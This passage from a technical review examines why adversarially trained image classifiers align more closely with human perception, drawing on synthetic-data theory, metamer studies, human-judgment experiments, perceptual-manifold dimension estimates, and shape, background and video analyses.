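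Objects in photographs are also hierarchical. An animal has a head, a head has eyes, and an eye has edges. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem covers a single layer of patterns, so it doesn't predict what a purified deep neuron should respond to.

The synthetic models also perform a different task from image classifiers. The autoencoders used by Gorton and Lewis and by Elimadi have to reproduce every feature, so ignoring a strong feature always increases their error. A classifier can ignore even a strong feature, such as the colour of the sky, if the label does not depend on it. The rule that robust training drops weak features and keeps strong ones may therefore fail for classifiers. Elimadi accepts that reconstruction is much less complex than classifying real data.

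None of the synthetic models includes a measure of how recognisable a feature is to people, so it remains an assumption that strong or pure features are recognisable.

### Features that several classes share

Li and Li give every class one robust and one non-robust feature of its own. Real classes share many features, such as wheels, which are evidence for both "car" and "truck". In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) call these shared features "cross-class features" and argue that they help a network resist attacks.

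Suppose a network scores a picture of a car. A feature that only cars have adds 1 to the score for "car", and the wheels add 1 to the scores for both "car" and "truck". "Car" then leads "truck" by 1 and "cat" by 2. If the network ignored the wheels, "car" would lead "cat" by only 1. The wheels don't help the network tell cars from trucks, but they make it twice as hard to change its answer from "car" to "cat".

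Wei and colleagues found that networks relied increasingly on features shared between classes until accuracy under attack on new images peaked. As adversarial training continued and robust overfitting set in, the networks shifted towards features specific to one class. The researchers use this shift to explain why soft labels, which give some probability to other classes, often help adversarial training. A soft label for a car can give some probability to "truck", so the network still benefits from detecting wheels, which both classes share. The evidence comes from tracking networks during training, so the shift could be a result of overfitting rather than its cause.

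The synthetic models described so far do not account for robust overfitting. The theorems of Li and Li and of Allen-Zhu and Li guarantee almost perfect accuracy under attack on new inputs, but they assume that the number of training examples grows as a power, possibly a large one, of the input's dimension. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, of 3,072 values each, may be far too few for the theorems to apply.

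The shift should also be visible in gradients. At the peak of robustness, the input gradient of the "car" score should include wheels, and later it should concentrate on details that only cars have. Gradients saved at several points in one training run would be enough to check this. If their content changes, "robust features" are not a fixed set that training either finds or misses.

### Letters as a middle step

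Images produced by a known procedure are an intermediate case between lists of numbers and photographs. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) built such a dataset, FONTS, for *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. It contains the letters A to J in many fonts, each randomly shifted, rotated, stretched or slanted. The researchers know the font, letter and transformation behind every image, so they know the data manifold exactly.

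This let Stutz and colleagues construct two kinds of attack. An ordinary attack can change any pixel, while an on-manifold attack changes only the transformation applied to the letter, so the result is always a properly drawn letter with a known label. They found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. They also found on-manifold adversarial examples, which are new images that the network gets wrong. Training on these improved accuracy on unaltered test images.

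FONTS could also remove a weakness in the measurements of Srinivas and colleagues, who had to estimate the manifold of CIFAR-10 with an autoencoder. The shifts, rotations and other transformations in FONTS have at most six adjustable numbers, so the tangent space at each letter has at most six dimensions. The images have 784 dimensions (28 by 28 pixels), so less than 1% of a random gradient's squared length would lie in the tangent space. Researchers could calculate this share directly for a robust network's gradients.

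The dataset would also expose an ambiguity in the manifold account. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network must stay somewhat sensitive along the manifold to tell the classes apart. But in FONTS, no small step along the manifold changes the label, because letters do not turn gradually into one another. The ideal gradient would therefore point from one letter towards another rather than lie in the tangent space.

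A gradient in the tangent space would look like an outline, because shifting a letter changes the brightness mainly at its edges. A gradient from C towards G would contain the bar that C lacks. Both might look "aligned" to a viewer, but only the second would show what distinguishes the classes.

### A more demanding synthetic test

FONTS still has plain backgrounds, and its letters have no labelled parts. A better test would use a program that draws simple vehicles and animals from parts such as wheels, windows, ears and legs. The parts would vary in size and position, and some would appear in several classes. Backgrounds would vary independently of the label, unlike the repeated letter "A" in Srinivas and colleagues' experiment. After an attack, the researchers could calculate which drawing most probably produced the altered pixels, to check whether the correct class had changed.

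The same data could serve all the explanations if the researchers changed one factor at a time:

- the number and strength of faint patterns that predict the label, to test selection
- the number of parts present in each image, to test purification
- the width of every layer, to test overlap
- the amount by which backgrounds vary, to test the manifold account
- the number of training images and the length of training, to see when robust overfitting begins

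Before training any network, the researchers would need to ask people how strong each pattern must be for them to notice it. They could then vary visibility and resistance to attack separately. A single pixel that differs from its surroundings by half the brightness range in all three colours is easy to see on a plain background, but an ℓ2 attacker can erase it with a change of length 0.87. The faint checkerboard described earlier is hard to notice, but erasing it from a large image takes a change of length 19.4.

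According to the selection view, if both patterns predicted the label, training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 should remove the visible pattern and keep the one people hardly see. The gradient would then become less recognisable as the network became more robust. If the visible pattern remained, something other than the norm budget would have to be the cause.

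## How closely robust image networks match human perception

Most of the evidence for perceptual alignment consists of pictures that researchers made and judged themselves. In stricter tests, researchers show such pictures to other people, or estimate what fraction of all possible images a network would classify as, for example, a dog. Adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception in most of these tests, but even the most robust networks confidently classify vast numbers of images that look like noise to people.

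### Images that look the same to a network

Two images are metamers for a network if they produce nearly the same activations in one of its layers. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used metamers to test whether people and networks ignore the same differences between images. The researchers started from random noise and changed it by gradient descent until its activations matched a photograph's, much as Engstrom and colleagues had done. They kept an image only if its activations were far closer to the photograph's than those of two random photographs are to each other, and if the network put both images in the same class. Groups of 20 to 23 people then sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

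People recognised fewer metamers from the deeper layers of ten standard networks, and did little better than guessing on those from the last layers. Metamers from all five adversarially trained networks were significantly easier to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. These results confirm, with outside observers, the contrast between standard and adversarially trained networks that Engstrom and colleagues had shown in pictures.

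Training on random changes as large as the adversarial ones didn't bring the same benefit. Kaur and colleagues did obtain recognisable images from networks trained on random noise, but they used far more of it. Their noise had standard deviations of 0.25 to 1, while a random change with an ℓ2 length of 3, a common adversarial budget, shifts a typical pixel value by only 0.008.

Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified AlexNets that were about equally robust. One smooths its activations before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex. The network that smooths its activations had much more recognisable metamers,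 mainly in its middle layers. None of the four explanations predicted this difference. A supporter of any of them would have to add that some ways of becoming robust bring a network closer to human perception than others.

Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those of adversarially trained networks. People and other networks generally recognised the same metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes quirks specific to one network. We should expect such quirks on the off-manifold view, because leftover starting weights differ between networks. If the standard network's metamers consisted mainly of non-robust features or dense mixtures that networks share, other networks should have recognised more of them.

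*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this conclusion. Late-layer metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but images that matched several networks at once could look natural, even when the networks had ordinary training. The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search without gradients for images that a network treats alike. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks classified these images far more accurately than they classified metamers made with gradients. Metamers made with gradients may therefore exaggerate how much a standard network's responses differ from human perception.

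### Changes that alter what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) studied the differences that a network reacts to, rather than the ones it ignores, which metamers reveal. They altered photographs of nine kinds of animal to change how ResNet-50 networks classified them. They then asked 119 people which animal they saw, showing each altered photograph for a fifth of a second. They concentrated on changes with an ℓ2 size of at most 30. By their estimate, random changes of that size don't affect which animal people see, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

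Attacks on a standard network hardly affected people's answers. But when the attacked network had been adversarially trained with a budget of 3, image changes of length 30 made people choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending in part of a photograph of the target animal, within the attack's budget, had no such effect. Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

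Gaziv and colleagues interpret the result as a previously undetected weakness in human vision. A simpler interpretation is that people correctly reported what was now in the picture. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of length 19, so a budget of 30 is enough to draw a different animal. On that interpretation, the experiment shows that a robust network's gradient can be used to find small changes that alter a picture's visible content. The match between people and robust networks is still imperfect, since people needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did.

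If either the overlap view or the implicit-model view is right, following the gradient should add content of the target class. The off-manifold view also fits two details of the results. Networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets shifted people's answers significantly less than those trained with ℓ2 budgets, as the view's linear example suggests. A training budget of 3 also worked much better than 1 and slightly better than 10, which is similar to the intermediate optimum that Srinivas and colleagues found for gradients.

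### Robust accuracy, and images that fool people too

The usual measure of progress is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a network that reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Based on hundreds of training runs, the paper estimates that larger networks and more data would raise this figure only to about 90%, and would require an impractical amount of compute.

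To find out why, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. They were right on about 64% of them, roughly a quarter less often than on the unaltered versions. If people classified all of the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

The team, which also used the language model GPT-4 as a rater, judged 727 of the images invalid because too few raters could see the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Leaving out all 727 would raise the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Three raters from the research team are a weak basis for an exact human limit, but the images that fooled both people and the network show that an attack at a standard budget can change what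 people see in a small photograph.

The selection view assumes that attacks within the budget leave intact the patterns people use. On CIFAR-10, this assumption fails for about 7% of test images when the attacked network is robust enough. Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to fail on photographs only once networks could withstand much larger changes. The CIFAR-10 result also supports perceptual alignment, since an attack on a robust network sometimes has to change what people see.

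*VanillaBench* (2026) reports more recent results, but its CIFAR-10 networks reach only 64% robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so it leaves out stronger networks such as that of Bartoldson and colleagues. On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the best robust accuracy is also about 64%. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one network reaches 87.28% robust accuracy and 95.51% accuracy on unaltered images. In the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ test, the robust networks were all less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained networks of the same design, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points.

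### The set of all images that a network calls a dog

The tests with people cover a limited number of images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to describe every image that a network would put in a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "dog" as the set of all inputs to which it gives a dog probability above 0.9. They sampled this set as follows:

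1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Take a gradient step that raises the logarithm of the dog probability.
3. Return any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 0.9.

They then estimated the dimension of the resulting cloud of images in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which the images vary substantially:

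participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the cloud's principal directions. Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a ratio of 2, while 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5 because most of the variance lies along the first direction.

The second estimate divides the distance from each sample to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. On a surface of dimension d, the share of samples for which this ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−d). In two dimensions, a quarter of samples have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, but in 20 dimensions only about one in a million do. Neighbours at nearly equal distances therefore indicate a high dimension. The method needs exponentially more samples as the dimension grows, so for networks it gives only a lower bound.

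A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The standard network in the table classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and none under attack:

| | Natural images of one class | Standard network | Most robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 250 |
| Two-neighbour estimate | about 20 | at least 500 | at least about 150 |

Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would not.

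The gap is even wider on ImageNet. For a standard ResNet-50, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. For CLIP, which matches images with captions, it was more than 135,000. The result was the same when the caption was a string of random letters, so the size of the set has little to do with the caption's meaning.

### From dimension to distance

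Salvatore and colleagues propose that the high dimension explains adversarial examples. If the set of images that a network calls a dog spreads in almost every direction, any picture should lie close to it. They illustrate this with a model in which the set is a filled ellipsoid with a random centre, d dimensions and half-axes whose root-mean-square length is R. For images with D pixel values,

average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + ( max(0, √(d/6) − R) )²

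The number 6 appears because two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has zero width adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other directions, only the part of the gap beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts.

In a simulation with 3,072 pixel values and half-axes of 6 to 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Two random images have an average squared distance of 512. For the distance to be small, the set must be large as well as high-dimensional. According to the formula, an ellipsoid with half-axes of length 1 in all 3,072 directions would still be at a squared distance of about 468.

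They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with widely varying robust accuracy. More robust networks had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, although nobody had trained them for this. As dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the manifold rose from nearly zero to about 600. These distances are upper limits, because gradient search may miss a closer point. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances and a similar ranking of networks.

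Salvatore and colleagues then looked at the samples themselves. The table gives the participation ratios they list for four of the networks:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | none |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none |
| 60.04% | dog 307, horse 289 | dog and horse |
| 71.07% | horse 140, dog 133, deer 80 | horse, dog and deer |

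Samples looked like their class only when they came from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. Almost all others looked like noise, even those from a network that withstood attacks on 43% of test images. On ImageNet, samples from the most robust networks showed textures, parts of objects and patches of consistent colour.

The samples also matched photographs only partly on two other measurements. In photographs, the strength of a pattern falls steeply as the pattern becomes finer. Samples from standard networks had about equal strength at all scales, as white noise does, and samples from robust networks were between white noise and photographs. The main directions in which the samples varied matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance, even for the most robust networks.

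Gaziv and colleagues had more success when they started from noise. People chose the intended animal about 70% of the time, although the pictures of some animals were often unconvincing. Their networks had trained on larger photographs with ℓ2 budgets. Their search had a budget of 30, whereas Salvatore and colleagues stopped as soon as the network was confident. People also had to choose one of nine animals, so a vague resemblance was enough.

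### What the measured dimension depends on

Each of these sets technically has full dimension. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so any image with a dog probability above 0.9 can be changed slightly in any direction and stay above 0.9. The two estimates therefore measure how widely the samples spread, which depends on where the search starts.

A tiny change to a noise image is enough to make a standard network confidently classify it as a dog, so the network's samples are almost the same as the noise they started from. A million images of pure noise with 3,072 values each would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the figure reported for the standard network. With 150,528 values each, the ratio would be about 131,000, which is close to the ImageNet result. The reported figures mainly confirm that almost any noise image is very close to one the network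 classifies as a dog, which is adversarial vulnerability measured from noise instead of from a real image.

Part of the correlation with robustness arises because the search has to move further in a robust network, which replaces more of the noise with structure that the samples share. The results for robust networks are still informative, because a long search could have ended in images with no visible content. Estimating the dimension from searches that start at photographs would show how much starting from noise contributes.

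The fixed threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes most correctly classified photographs from a robust network's own perceptual manifold. Some of the reduction in dimension may occur because the threshold limits robust networks to unusually extreme images. Setting the threshold at each network's typical confidence would test this.

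The human side of the comparison is only a stand-in, because nobody has sampled all the images that people would confidently call a dog, which also include noisy photographs, drawings and silhouettes. Noise alone would change the comparison only slightly. Based on the distances from Gaziv and colleagues, adding random noise of length 30 to ImageNet photographs would raise a participation ratio of 20 to about 24.

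More basically, people can answer "none of these", while the networks have to divide their confidence among the listed classes. Even an ideal classifier can therefore be confident about inputs that never occur. In the earlier example of two classes centred at 1 and −1, it gives class A a probability above 0.9 for every number above 1.1, including 100. A large perceptual manifold is therefore a defect in a network meant to recognise dogs, but not necessarily in one meant only to tell dogs from cats.

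None of the four explanations predicted these dimensions. A strong version of the implicit-model view implies that robust networks should generally produce realistic samples, but most samples were not realistic. The off-manifold view describes behaviour near real images and makes no clear prediction for noise. Purification fits the direction of the change. A purified neuron responds only when a substantial amount of its pattern is present, so the search has to add that pattern.

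Salvatore and colleagues argue that the selection view can't explain the results, because robust networks compress the whole set and don't just ignore certain features. This objection isn't decisive, because a network that no longer responds to faint patterns has lost the easiest ways to become confident about noise, so selection could also lengthen the search and narrow the range of samples.

### Shape and texture

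Another way to compare networks with people is to remove one kind of visual information and see whether accuracy falls. Standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, such as fur, while people rely more on shape. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, repainted test photographs in other artistic styles, which changes textures but mostly keeps outlines. They tested ResNet-18 networks on Caltech-256, a set of photographs of 257 kinds of object, and on a small version of ImageNet. For the repainted images, they counted only those whose originals a network had classified correctly:

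| Training | Caltech-256, original | Caltech-256, repainted | Tiny ImageNet, original | Tiny ImageNet, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.32% | 16.83% | 72.02% | 7.25% |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 69.04% | 9.75% | 60.35% | 7.16% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 1 | 79.11% | 22.07% | 69.42% | 18.31% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8 | 66.41% | 19.75% | 54.42% | 18.81% |

The undertrained network controls for the lower accuracy of robust networks. It did no better than the standard one on repainted images, so lower accuracy doesn't by itself reduce reliance on texture. Robust networks also did better than standard ones when Zhang and Zhu pushed every pixel value towards 0 or 1, which removes texture but sharpens edges. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) later found that robust networks again did better on stylised images, black-and-white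 images and silhouettes.

Robust networks are still far from human performance on this measure, since they misclassified about four-fifths of the repainted images. The selection view best explains the shift, because fine texture often consists of small pixel differences that an attacker can erase, while an outline usually has strong contrast. But it doesn't predict that a budget of 1 would help about as much as a budget of 8. The gain appears at small budgets, as recognisable gradients did in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments.

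Relying less on texture does not by itself make a network's responses human-like. Feather and colleagues made metamers from networks trained on stylised images, which is known to reduce reliance on texture. People found these metamers as hard to recognise as those from standard networks.

### Backgrounds

A robust network can also use a picture's background. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined inverse adversarial training, a variant that also uses images altered to make the network more confident in the correct class. They mapped which regions of each picture contributed most to the network's answer. These alterations shifted the important regions from the object towards the background. The shift grew with the size of the alteration and was larger in a network trained with the inverse method than in one trained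 with the usual adversarial method.

Luo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell sharply for some classes but hardly changed, or even rose, for others. They conclude that robust networks need the surroundings to recognise some objects and are misled by them for others. People use context too, so a gradient that highlights the background may still be consistent with human perception, even though it doesn't isolate the object.

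The manifold view predicts this difference between classes. Srinivas and colleagues count a background as signal if it predicts the label, so the ideal classifier's gradient would include the background for some classes and not others. The shift as confidence grows resembles the earlier failure in which a network appeared to associate horses with blue sky, because in both cases raising the class probability can strengthen whatever appears with the object in the training photographs. The selection view allows networks to rely on backgrounds, since large areas of sky or grass can survive a small attack, but the purification and overlap models contain nothing that corresponds to a background.

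### Straighter paths through video

If each frame of a video is a point, the frames trace a path. Earlier research found that, for natural video, this path is straighter in human visual representations than in the raw pixels. *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) measured how sharply the path turns at each frame in the internal representations of many networks. The networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the results don't describe recent systems.

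Standard image classifiers generally made the path more curved than in the pixels. Every adversarially trained classifier had a straighter path than its standard counterpart, and for most it was also straighter than in the pixels. ℓ2 training straightened the path more than ℓ∞ training. A robust ResNet-50's predictions were also more stable from one frame to the next. Robustness to ordinary image damage, such as blur, did not produce the same straightening.

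The effect did not appear in networks that divide a picture into regions or predict the next frame. Straightness is therefore a similarity to human vision that adversarial training produces only for some tasks. It doesn't show that a network recognises the same features as people, because very different features could change smoothly over time.

None of the four explanations predicted straighter paths, but the off-manifold view offers a plausible reason for them. Frames of a video also differ in camera noise and compression errors, and a standard network may react strongly to these. Its representation would then jump from frame to frame even when the scene moves smoothly. Measuring the angles on computer-generated video, with and without added noise, would show whether those reactions account for the extra curvature.
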